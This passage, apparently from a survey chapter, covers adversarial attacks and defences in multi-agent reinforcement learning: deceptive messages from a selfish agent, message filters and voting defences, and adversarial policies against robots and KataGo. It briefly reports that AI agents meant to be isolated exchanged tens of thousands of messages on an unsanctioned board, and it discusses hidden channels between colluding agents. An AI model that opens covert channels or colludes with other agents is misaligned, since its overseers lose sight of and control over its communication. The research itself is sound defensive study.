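Blumenkamp and Prorok tested an adversary that sends its own messages. They first trained teams on a grid where each agent encodes what it sees around it as a list of numbers and sends the list to agents within range. The receivers add up the messages, apply further learned calculations and pass the result on, so information can travel several steps. A selfish agent then took one member's place and learned while the rest of the team stayed fixed.

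The agents had three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explore a map, and each earns a reward for every cell it is the first to enter. The split version rewards only cells on one side of the map. In path planning, each of sixteen agents earns a reward for every step it spends at its own goal, and no two agents can occupy the same cell. The table gives average returns per agent. In the silent condition, the selfish agent cannot send messages to the others.

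| Task | Agents | Original team | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

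The silent condition separates the effect of the messages from the effect of losing a helpful teammate. In path planning, the other agents lost about one point each when the selfish agent was silent, and another nineteen when it sent messages. In coverage, the messages account for 13 of the 21.5 points lost. The selfish agent earned more than twice as much with messages as without them in all three tasks, although its silent results in path planning varied so widely that the exact ratio there is unreliable.

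To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an honest agent's observation from its message. The network decoded the selfish agent's messages into a false picture of the cells that agent had covered. The other agents had also learned to read only honest messages, and their own estimates of which cells were covered became wrong too. The messages therefore misled them, even if the selfish agent was only using a different code.

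When Blumenkamp and Prorok put the agents in physically separate areas, so that they no longer competed for cells, the messages had no effect on performance. A selfish sender has a reason to lie only if the receiver's actions affect the sender's reward.

The training method used information that an outsider would rarely have. It adjusts the selfish agent's network weights $\theta_n$ in the direction

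$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta_n} \log \pi_j(a_j \mid z)\; A_n(s)\Bigr]$$

where $z$ stands for all the agents' observations and $A_n(s)$ measures how much better things went for the selfish agent than expected. The sum runs over every agent $j$, because the others' actions depend on the selfish agent's messages. Calculating those terms means tracing the effect of a message through the other agents' networks, which requires their weights. Standen and colleagues classify this as a black-box attack, but in the terms used here it is white-box during training.

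Retraining the team removed most of the damage. Blumenkamp and Prorok describe the retrained team as on par with the original, which is accurate for two of the tasks. In coverage, it scored 60.8, compared with 67.1 for the original team, and was closer to what the other agents earned alongside a selfish agent that sent no messages. The retrained team may have learned to ignore the false messages or to decode them, and the returns alone are not enough to tell which. The difference would matter against a new adversary, which could send true messages to beat a team that inverts false ones. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training the team and the adversary together for future work.

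### Repairing altered messages

Xue and colleagues did let the attacker learn again, and their defence was less effective. They attacked three existing communication methods. In one experiment, three predators had to coordinate to catch six prey on a small grid. A hijacked predator learned to alter its messages to lower the team's reward, with a penalty for straying far from the original message, and it did not need the other agents' weights. The team's return fell by 40% in one version of the task and by 33% in another that penalised failed catches.

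At the start of the attacker's training, when its changes were close to random noise, the team's return barely fell. Tests with random errors can therefore miss a serious weakness.

The defence is a two-stage filter. A detector estimates whether each message needs repair, and a second network tries to reconstruct the original. The filter trains on labels that identify the altered messages and on copies of the messages before the attack, which are available in a simulator where the defender also runs the attack. In the predator task, the filter gradually restored the team's return to nearly its old level. In an easy traffic-junction task, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. In the hard version, the attack lowered the rate from 94.9% to 88.8%, and it rose to 93.2% with the filter, but the margins of error were seven to eight points, too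 wide to tell how much the filter helped.

Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it. The predators' return fell again, by about 30% and 20% in the two versions. The repair had worked against one particular attacker. They therefore recast the problem as a zero-sum game in which the defender looks for

$$\max_{\zeta}\, \min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr]$$

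where $\zeta$ is the filter, $\xi$ is the attacker's policy, and $r_t$ is the team's reward.

They approximate a solution by keeping a growing collection of policies for each side. In each round, they estimate how well every filter does against every attacker, find an equilibrium mixture over the current collections, and train a new best response for each side to add to that side's collection. In the two-door game, for example, the receiver's collection might contain only "follow the message" and the sender's only "tell the truth".

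1. The sender's best response is to lie, so its collection now contains truth and lies.
2. The receiver's best response to lying is to do the opposite of the message. With two policies on each side, the equilibrium is for both to choose at random, and the receiver wins half its games.
3. Against a sender that lies half the time, the receiver's best response is to use its sensor, which wins 70%.

No further addition helps either side, so the process ends at the game value of 0.7 instead of cycling as independent learning can.

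With neural networks, each best response is only approximate, and the collections stay small. The filters that Xue and colleagues trained this way, against a variety of attackers, beat their single filters in all eight reported scenarios, including two with two hijacked agents. The improvements were modest, ranging from about 2% to 11%, and the smallest was within the margin of error.

Two 2026 models from the previous section, Kazari and Dán's Bayesian game and the Joint-Adversarial Dec-POMDP, widen the variety of attackers further. Neither is specific to messages, and in both the designer still decides which attackers the team will meet.

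### Checking messages against each other

A receiver with several senders can compare their messages without needing examples of attacks. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, developed a filter for agents that report what they see around them. Agents that are close together should see similar things. The filter uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability model for quantities that vary across space, to learn how strongly observations depend on distance and direction.

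For each sender, the filter compares three explanations: the message is true, it describes a plausible scene unrelated to the sender's surroundings, or it describes an implausible scene. It then multiplies each message by the probability that it is true and adds up the results. For example, suppose two neighbouring drones agree on 95% of readings when both are honest, a liar's reading agrees with an honest one half the time, and each sender is honest with probability 0.9. If a drone's reading disagrees with that of a neighbour known to be honest, the drone's probability of being honest falls to $0.045 / (0.045 + 0.05)$, or about 47%. If the readings agree, it rises to about 94%.

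The computation needed to check every combination of explanations grows quickly with the number of senders. With three explanations per sender, six senders have $3^6 = 729$ combinations, but only 13 if at most one of them is lying.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter on six agents that each see a small patch of a photograph and decide together whether the photograph shows an aeroplane or a car. The table shows how much one adversary raised the team's loss (a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes) and how much of that increase the filter removed.

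| Adversary | What it knows | Increase in loss without the filter | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Has no aim | 4.7% | 33% |
| Naive | How the team uses messages, but not that it filters them | 578% | 99.7% |
| Cautious | That some filter may exist, so it keeps its messages within the normal range | 61.8% | 97.5% |
| Omniscient | Exactly how the filter works | 34.2% | About 15% |

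In the bottom row, the filter appears almost useless against an informed adversary because that adversary had restrained its messages to get past it. An adversary that knew there was no filter would behave like the naive one and raise the loss by 578%. With the filter, the worst of the four adversaries raises it by about 29%. When there was no adversary, the filter added only 0.1% to the loss.

These results depend on overlap between honest agents' observations. If each agent sees something the others cannot, an unusual message may be the most valuable one, and the filter cannot distinguish it from a plausible lie. The filter also treats each moment separately, so a sender's past lies do not affect how its later messages are filtered. To account for them, a receiver would have to combine the filter with the kind of belief that Li and colleagues use.

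### Voting on what to do

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) present another defence, with a proof of its robustness, in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. An agent receives $n$ messages, and an attacker may change up to $C$ of them in any way. During training, the agent learns to act on a random subset of $k$ messages. When deployed, it computes an action for every subset of $k$ messages and combines these actions.

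There are $\binom{n}{k}$ subsets, and $\binom{n-C}{k}$ of them contain no altered message. If the actions are separate options, such as left and right, the agent takes the one with the most votes. Altered messages can influence at most

$$\binom{n}{k} - \binom{n-C}{k}$$

votes. If the winning action has more votes than this, at least one clean subset must have voted for it. The agent therefore does something it might also have done without an attack.

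If the action is a number, such as a speed, the agent takes the median of the proposed values. This works if clean subsets are in the majority:

$$\binom{n-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

The median then lies between the lowest and highest values from clean subsets, because otherwise more than half of all the values would lie on one side of it. For actions with several components, the agent takes the median of each component separately. With $k = 1$, the condition becomes $n - C > n/2$, or $C < n/2$, so honest messages must outnumber altered ones.

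Larger subsets give the agent more information but are more likely to include an altered message. With nine messages, two of them altered, 21 of the 36 pairs are clean, which is enough, but only 35 of the 84 triples are, which is too few. Sun and colleagues therefore used pairs in their experiments, where each agent received eight or nine messages. In a food-collecting game and a simulated inventory problem, agents that used the vote did about as well with one or two adversaries as with none. With three adversaries, the guarantee no longer applies, but these agents still did better than the alternatives.

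Agents without a defence did much worse under attack, and sometimes worse than agents that never communicated. Training against two learned adversaries gave no better protection than ordinary training. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' freedom to change several messages in any way. Li and colleagues had more success training against an adversary, but their adversary controlled one agent's moves, and their agents also learned to estimate which agent was the traitor.

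The guarantee is only that an action lies among, or between, those that honest messages support, not that the action is good. If one honest agent out of nine has seen the prize and the others are guessing, their votes may outweigh the only useful message. The guarantee also gives no protection in the original two-door game, where the receiver gets a single message and $C$ would have to be zero.

The count can also be wrong in practice. If honest agents pass on what they have heard, as in the networks that Blumenkamp and Prorok used, one hijacked agent can influence several of the messages that reach the victim. An adversary that can pose as extra senders can send a majority of the messages itself.

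### Channels that the model leaves out

All of these defences depend on the modeller having listed every way agents can communicate. The observation function includes only the listed channels, so a policy that is optimal in the modelled game may fail if other channels exist.

Suppose the receiver in the two-door game hears two senders, follows them when they agree and uses its sensor when they do not. Both senders are hostile, but only one sees the prize. If they cannot communicate, the other has to guess, so they can agree on the wrong door at most half the time. The receiver uses its sensor in the remaining games and wins 35% of all games. Adding only a private channel between the senders lets them agree on the wrong door every time, and the receiver never wins. Xue and colleagues assume there is no such channel, because their attackers avoid communicating with each other to escape detection.

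A modeller can add a newly discovered channel to the POSG by enlarging the action sets and the observation function, but the model does not help to find such channels. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

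The formalism can describe agents built on language models. An agent's history is the text and tool output it has received and what it has written, and sending a message is one of its actions. But any file, web page or shared program that one agent can change and another can read is a possible channel, so writing a complete observation function is much harder than in a grid world.

The experiments in this section all used agents trained for one narrow task, such as covering a grid or managing stock, and none used language models. The vote that Sun and colleagues propose needs only the actions an agent would take on different sets of messages, so a language-model agent could use it, though it would have to run the model once for each set. The Gaussian-process filter would be harder to transfer because it needs numerical reports from known positions, which ordinary text does not provide.

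## Natural adversarial examples: attacks through ordinary actions

In a natural adversarial example, the adversary influences what the victim sees only by changing the world. The adversary $j$ picks an ordinary action $a_j$, the transition function moves the world to a new state $s'$, and the observation function gives the victim $i$ a genuine observation of that state. If observations depend only on the new state, the victim sees $o_i$ with probability

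$$P(o_i \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\; O(o_i \mid s')$$

The adversary's action affects this probability only through $T$. An *adversarial policy* is a policy that has learned to create, through $T$ alone, situations that the victim handles badly.

An observation perturbation, by contrast, falsifies $o_i$ after $O$ has produced it, which requires access that few outsiders have. In Gleave and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, pedestrians and other drivers can change what the car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data, but cannot alter the record of anyone else's orders.

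In image recognition, "natural adversarial example" usually means an unaltered photograph that a classifier gets wrong, whether or not anyone arranged the scene. In a game, another player creates the misleading situation to increase its own reward, and can do so again whenever it would benefit.

A victim can also lose because its opponent is good at the game. Before calling a loss an attack on the victim's policy, one needs to know how much less a better policy would have lost.

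### A blocked sensor

This version of the two-door game has no messages. The adversary sees where the prize is and may cover the receiver's sensor before the sensor takes a reading. An uncovered sensor is right with probability 0.7, as before, and a covered one always reads "unclear". If the receiver opens the correct door, it earns 1 and the adversary loses 1.

Suppose the receiver trained in games where the sensor occasionally failed for reasons unrelated to the prize. After an unclear reading, L and R earned the same reward on average, and training happened to settle on L. The trained receiver follows clear readings and always opens L after an unclear one. The receiver wins 70% of games if nobody covers the sensor.

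The most damaging adversary covers the sensor only when the prize is behind R. The receiver then gets an unclear reading, opens L and loses. When the prize is behind L, the sensor works normally and the receiver wins 70% of the time. Its average return is therefore 0.7 / 2 = 0.35.

No receiver could have avoided all of this loss. An adversary that always covers the sensor leaves every receiver guessing, which holds it to 0.5. A receiver that follows clear readings and tosses a coin after unclear ones can guarantee 0.5, because it wins at least half the time wherever the prize is and whatever the adversary does. The game value is therefore 0.5, and the loss has two parts:

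$$0.7 - 0.35 = \underbrace{(0.7 - 0.5)}_{\text{harder game}} + \underbrace{(0.5 - 0.35)}_{\text{weak policy}}$$

Even a perfect receiver would lose the first 0.2 to a competent opponent. Better training could recover only the other 0.15, which is the receiver's contribution to exploitability.

Retraining the receiver against this adversary can teach it to win every game, but it will fail if the adversary reverses its policy. The adversary leaves the sensor uncovered only when the prize is behind L, so the receiver can learn that a clear reading means L, even if the sensor reads R, and that an unclear reading means R. If the adversary then switches to covering the sensor only when the prize is behind L, the same receiver never wins.

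Suppose instead that half the retraining games are against the adversary and half are against an opponent that never covers the sensor. The best policy is then to follow clear readings and open R after unclear ones. This policy does well against both training opponents, but it only moves the original weakness from one door to the other.

| Receiver | Sensor never covered | Covered only if prize is at R | Covered only if prize is at L | Always covered | Worst case |
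|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Retrained against the adversary alone | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Retrained against both opponents | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Tosses a coin after unclear readings | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both retrained receivers score higher against the adversary they trained on than the receiver with the best worst-case score does. An owner who tests only against that adversary would therefore choose the wrong policy.

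### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked neural networks (the "victims") that controlled simulated robots in four two-player games. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the adversary for a win and penalising it for a loss or a draw. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not its weights.

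In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, they replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observation with a fixed, typical starting value, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing.

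| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, the ordinary blocker became more effective, as expected, but the adversarial one became almost harmless. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically getting in its way. Odd behaviour alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this game.

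Extra information can hurt a trained policy that responds badly to it, although Gleave and colleagues note that it never hurts an ideal Bayesian agent. In the blocked-sensor game, the trained receiver wins 35% of its games under attack, while a receiver with no sensor could win half by always opening the same door.

The attack's success varied by game and victim. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, a player that falls loses, so the adversary could not lie down and instead learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse in a version with four-legged robots.

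Gleave and colleagues attribute this last result to the size of the victim's observation. The adversary's joints account for 24 of the numbers a humanoid victim sees, but only 15 for a four-legged victim. The evidence for this explanation is limited because a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

Retraining had similar effects to those in the two-door game. A runner retrained only against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but lost its skill against an ordinary blocker. A runner retrained against both kept most of that skill, though the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner.

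The new adversaries won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them. This tactic is closer to ordinary blocking, so retraining may have removed the original confusion even though the win rates did not improve. Gleave and colleagues thought the defence was promising enough to try on a larger scale.

### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were clumsy by human standards, and more capable victims might not have the same weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of them by surrounding them. Both players see the whole board, so the attack does not depend on hidden information.

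KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in *visits* per move. Wang and colleagues assumed *grey-box* access, meaning the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see its weights. When searching ahead, their adversary used this access to predict KataGo's replies.

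The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while ahead on points. This attack depended on the scoring rules for computer Go, but KataGo had trained under those rules. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

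They repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it all. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the threat only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, already a superhuman level, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of games to this adversary. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

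Wang and colleagues had to rule out that they had simply trained a better Go player. They looked for and found a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players up to top professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's wins are therefore clearly due to a weakness in KataGo. Go is too large for anyone to calculate KataGo's worst-case loss exactly, but these wins set a lower limit on it.

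Other Go programs shared the weakness, and a human could exploit it too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary had learned to predict only KataGo. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

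### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This worked against the existing adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000, with a variation on the same attack.

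Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They first attacked later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of this training. In one adversary's new attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Other adversaries used new forms of the ring attack. KataGo's developer added examples from two of these adversaries to the training data, but another ring attack still beat a May 2024 version in most games.

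In the second defence, the victim and the adversary trained in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the improved victim. With 256 visits, each trained victim won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against, and it could beat the earlier ones too. But the last adversary in the series, and another that Tseng and colleagues trained separately, could beat the final victim.

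The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It also lost to ring attacks. They concluded that the most likely remaining cause was self-play, in which a program never faces an opponent that plays differently from itself.

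| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | First ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring attack after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
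| Victim after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack after more training | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained adversary appears highly effective at 512 visits but nearly harmless at 4,096. The defences did increase the compute needed for a successful attack, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind could plausibly increase it enough to make exploiting KataGo impractical.

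However, attacking still took much less computation than defending. The last adversary in the nine-round series used 26% of the computation that had gone into its victim, and the separately trained one used less than 5%. The programs had to learn each variation of the ring attack separately, although according to Tseng and colleagues, humans see only subtle differences between the variations and find them all about equally easy to counter.

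### One hijacked teammate

A cooperative team gives an adversary more victims to mislead, and the team's members influence one another. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the attacker controls one member of a team whose other members have fixed policies. The paper formulates the attack as a POSG in which all adversaries share one reward and all victims share another. Many of the same researchers published a separate Bayesian-game defence that year.

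An adversary can learn from its own reward alone, as the ones in the robot games did. Li and colleagues add a second term that rewards influence over the victims:

$$r_t^{\text{total}} = r_t^{\alpha} + \lambda I_t$$

where $r_t^{\alpha}$ is the adversary's ordinary reward, $I_t$ measures its influence, and $\lambda$ sets how much influence counts. With $\lambda = 0$, this is the method of Gleave and colleagues applied to a team.

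A common measure of influence between two agents is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. Leaving out the state and the other agents' actions, on which every term also depends, it is

$$H(a^{\nu}) - H(a^{\nu} \mid a^{\alpha})$$

where $a^{\alpha}$ is the adversary's action, $a^{\nu}$ is the victim's next action, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The trouble is that an adversary can score well by adapting to the victims. For example, a robot that always heads where its teammates are about to go makes their movements easy to predict from its own, without changing what they do.

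Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term, which rewards this kind of imitation. They also replace the first term with a measure of how close the victims' expected actions are to harmful target actions. A second learning agent chooses these targets by trial and error during the adversary's training. When the researchers used ordinary mutual information instead, the attack often did worse than with no influence term.

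A test of the attack used ten small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. The adversary trained in simulation and then controlled one real robot. Under four other attacks, the adversary's robot moved away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine left the group and joined the adversary's robot. Over ten trials per method, the new attack earned significantly more reward than each of the other four.

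These outcomes correspond to the two parts of the loss in the blocked-sensor game. If one of ten robots stays away, no policy for the other nine can bring all ten together, so this loss comes from the harder game. The robot that followed the adversary could have stayed with the group, so its departure comes from a weakness in its policy.

The attack did better than its rivals in ten of twelve tasks, half of them StarCraft II battles and half involving simulated robots. In one battle, the victims split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and they spread their fire over several targets instead of concentrating it. These comparisons are between attacks, so they do not show how much of the damage came merely from losing a useful teammate.

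Li and colleagues describe the attack as black-box because it does not use the victims' weights or rewards. During training, however, the adversary uses the full state of the simulated world and must play many games against the victims. Once deployed, it relies on its own observations.

### An adversary that sees only part of the world

In the robot games, the adversary saw almost everything, and in Go it saw the whole board. *SUB-PLAY* tests adversaries with a limited view in two pursuit games, where a team of predators chases faster prey. The victims are the predators, which see the full state. The attacker controls the prey, which may fail to see a predator because a sensor fails at random, the predator is too far away or a forest hides it.

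The method trains a separate policy for each number of predators that a prey can currently see, so with three predators there are four policies, for zero to three visible predators. Some of these situations are rare. In one example, the prey saw no predators in only 4% of time steps, which gave the policy for zero visible predators little to learn from. The method therefore shares experience between policies, especially those for similar numbers of visible predators.

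On average, the attack reduced the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of its normal level, depending on what limited the prey's view. Training the attack took about 2.4% of the time spent training the predators. But the normal level was measured against prey that moved in a straight line at a fixed speed and changed direction only after a collision. Almost any competent prey might be harder to catch, so the drop alone does not show that the predators' policy has a particular weakness.

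Other results in the paper indicate that the attack exploited something specific to its victims and did not just produce better prey. With two prey, three predators and a 25% rate of sensor failure, the predators made a catch in 90% of games against the simple prey and 92% against prey trained by self-play. Against prey trained specifically to beat these predators, the catch rate fell to 78% with the ordinary method and 58% with *SUB-PLAY*. But predators that followed a simple rule of their own caught the *SUB-PLAY* prey in 31% of games, slightly more than the 26% for the simple prey.

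How much the prey could see made little difference to the catch rate, which in the same setting was 63% when they saw every predator and 64% when they saw none. The prey had learned to flee to the edge of the map at top speed, which requires little knowledge of where the predators are. Hiding the victims' positions from possible attackers may therefore give an owner little protection.

### Training against more opponents

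Retraining fails in these cases for the same reason as in the two-door game, where a receiver that trains against one blocker learns that blocker's habits. Training against a wider range of opponents should help if the range includes the kinds of attack the victim will face. Ahuja's Battleship experiments, in which the adversary attacks simply by placing its ships, give some evidence for this.

The nine-round Go experiment shows that a large collection of opponents can still be too narrow. Each adversary started from the previous one, and all nine used some form of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues identify this lack of variety as one of two main gaps. The other is that victims generalise poorly from each attack they learn to resist. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the victims to resist them.

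Both Go papers suggest methods that maintain a population of strategies, such as the growing collections that Xue and colleagues used to defend messages. With exact best responses, that process would reach the value of 0.5 in the blocked-sensor game. In Go, best responses can only be approximated, and neither paper tests the approach. Tseng and colleagues also mention DeepNash, which others have used to approximate an equilibrium in the board game Stratego. Stratego's game tree is vastly larger than Go's, so size alone does not necessarily rule out such methods.

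A defender can also prepare a population of victim policies and switch between them. *SUB-PLAY* tests this defense, called an *ensemble*. When the attacker could train against all of the policies, the ensemble reduced the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3% in every setting. When the attacker could train against only a third of them, the change in effectiveness ranged from a 43% reduction to a 10% increase. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping some policies secret, and it would shrink as the attacker encountered them. *SUB-PLAY* recommends replacing policies regularly and making them more diverse.

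The blocked-sensor game shows that the members of a useful ensemble need different weaknesses. If every receiver in the ensemble opens L after an unclear reading, switching between them achieves nothing. If half open L and half open R, choosing a receiver at random before each game guarantees 0.5, even if the adversary knows both policies. Training several copies of the same network in the same way may not produce such differences.

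Some defences are designed to provide a guarantee. According to *SUB-PLAY*, PATROL is meant to bring the victim closer to an equilibrium in two-player games. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) considers attackers with only partial control over the adversary and proposes training the two sides at different speeds, as Li and colleagues did in their Bayesian-game defence.

That defence is also the best evidence here for training with adversarial teammates, because its simulated traitors attacked through their actions. However, Li and colleagues did not test any defence against the minority-influence attack.

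Attack methods also continue to change. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that uses large language models and tries to identify critical states. A defender who trains only against attacks from older methods may remain vulnerable to those found by newer ones.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the victim keep learning while adversaries try to exploit it. An attacker would then have to adapt to a policy that keeps changing. But the attacker could also exploit the victim's learning rule, as was possible with the receiver that judged its sender by past accuracy.

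## Tampered observations and messages: extending the game

In a POSG, no player acts between the observation function $O$ drawing an observation and an agent receiving it, so an adversary has no turn in which to read the observation and then change it.

The adversary can still interfere through its actions, because the observation function $O$ can depend on the joint action. For example, it could have an action that makes the receiver's next reading wrong. But it must choose that action before the reading exists, so it cannot tamper only in rounds when the sensor would have been right.

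### One agent and a false state

In the state-adversarial MDP, described earlier, the agent sees a false state $v(s)$ while the world continues from the true state $s$. Every finite MDP with discounted rewards has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a state-adversarial MDP may not have one. The agent may then have to give up reward from one starting state to do better from another.

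Suppose a single agent must pick which of two doors, L or R, has the prize. Without interference, it would see the correct door, but an adversary can show it either one. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent picks L after seeing L, and $y$ the probability that it picks L after seeing R. If the prize is behind L, the adversary shows whichever door makes the agent less likely to pick L, so the agent wins with probability $\min(x, y)$. If the prize is behind R, the agent wins with probability $1 - \max(x, y)$. These probabilities sum to at most 1.

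| Policy | Worst case, prize behind L | Worst case, prize behind R |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the door it sees | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick L | 1 | 0 |
| Always pick R | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy is best for both doors, and every deterministic policy does worse than the coin toss for at least one of them. To choose between the last three policies, the agent needs to know how likely each door is. If the doors are equally likely, all three policies average 0.5.

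The adversary knows the state but the agent no longer does, so the agent can gain from using its history, which an MDP agent never needs. If the prize stays behind the same door for ten rounds and the agent learns each time whether it won, it knows where the prize is after the first round. It can then ignore what the adversary shows it and win 9.5 rounds on average, while an agent without memory can guarantee an average of only 5.

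### The survey's extended games

Standen and colleagues use the *observation-adversarial POSG* to model false observations in games with several agents. It keeps the seven parts of a POSG and adds four for each agent $i$.

| Added part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perturbation function $v_i$ | Produces the altered observation |
| Tempo $\Theta_i$ | Determines whether an attack takes place in a given state |
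| Magnitude $\Delta_i$ | Sets the largest change to any one element of the observation |
| Scope $\Sigma_i$ | Picks out the elements that the attack changes in a given state |

If the original observation is $o_i$, the agent receives

$$o_i' = \begin{cases} v_i(o_i,\, \Delta_i,\, \Sigma_i(s)) & \text{if } \Theta_i(s) \le \alpha \\ o_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\alpha$ is missing from the list of parts, so the modeller has to supply it.

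In the two-door game, an attack is an observation perturbation if its scope contains only the sensor reading, and a communication perturbation if its scope contains only the message. None of the eight models in the survey's table can represent a communication perturbation. The magnitude suits continuous quantities such as distances and pixel values, but it is of little use here because a reading of L can only stay the same or change completely. All the observation attacks the survey found altered continuous values, and Standen and colleagues say it is unclear how well such attacks would work on discrete ones.

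The *action-robust POSG* does the same for actions. A function $v_i(o_i, a_i, \Delta_i)$ replaces the agent's chosen action, with a tempo and a magnitude but no scope. Standen and colleagues saw no need for a game that alters both observations and actions, since an adversary that controls the action can already achieve what it would want from a false observation. But they suggest that a combined attack might succeed with smaller changes to each.

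For *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues start from an "adversarial POSG", which they credit to the 2025 journal version of the survey. Their own variant describes an attack on the messages that reach a single victim, and has 14 parts. Eight describe the environment, including a set of possible messages. The other six describe the attack:

- a function that alters a message
- the probability of an attack in each state
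- the maximum distance between the original and altered messages
- a rule for choosing the victim
- a rule for choosing which of its messages to alter
- the number $k$ of messages altered

The tempo is now a probability, so the game needs no separate threshold.

In all these games, the altering function is part of the definition, and no agent has the job of choosing it. If the function and its timing are fixed, one can absorb them into the observation function. For an attack that takes place at every step, the new function is

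$$O'(o' \mid s, a, s') = \sum_{o\,:\,v(o) = o'} O(o \mid s, a, s')$$

and the result is a plain POSG, just as the fixed liar's messages fitted into a POMDP. Only an adversary that adapts its tampering to the victim needs something more, because somebody has to choose $v$.

### Tampering as an extra player's move

One can add that somebody as a player, the *tamperer*, and split each time step in two:

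1. The agents choose a joint action $a$. The state moves to $s'$ and $O$ draws the observations $o$, but nobody receives them yet. The game's new state is the pair $(s', o)$.
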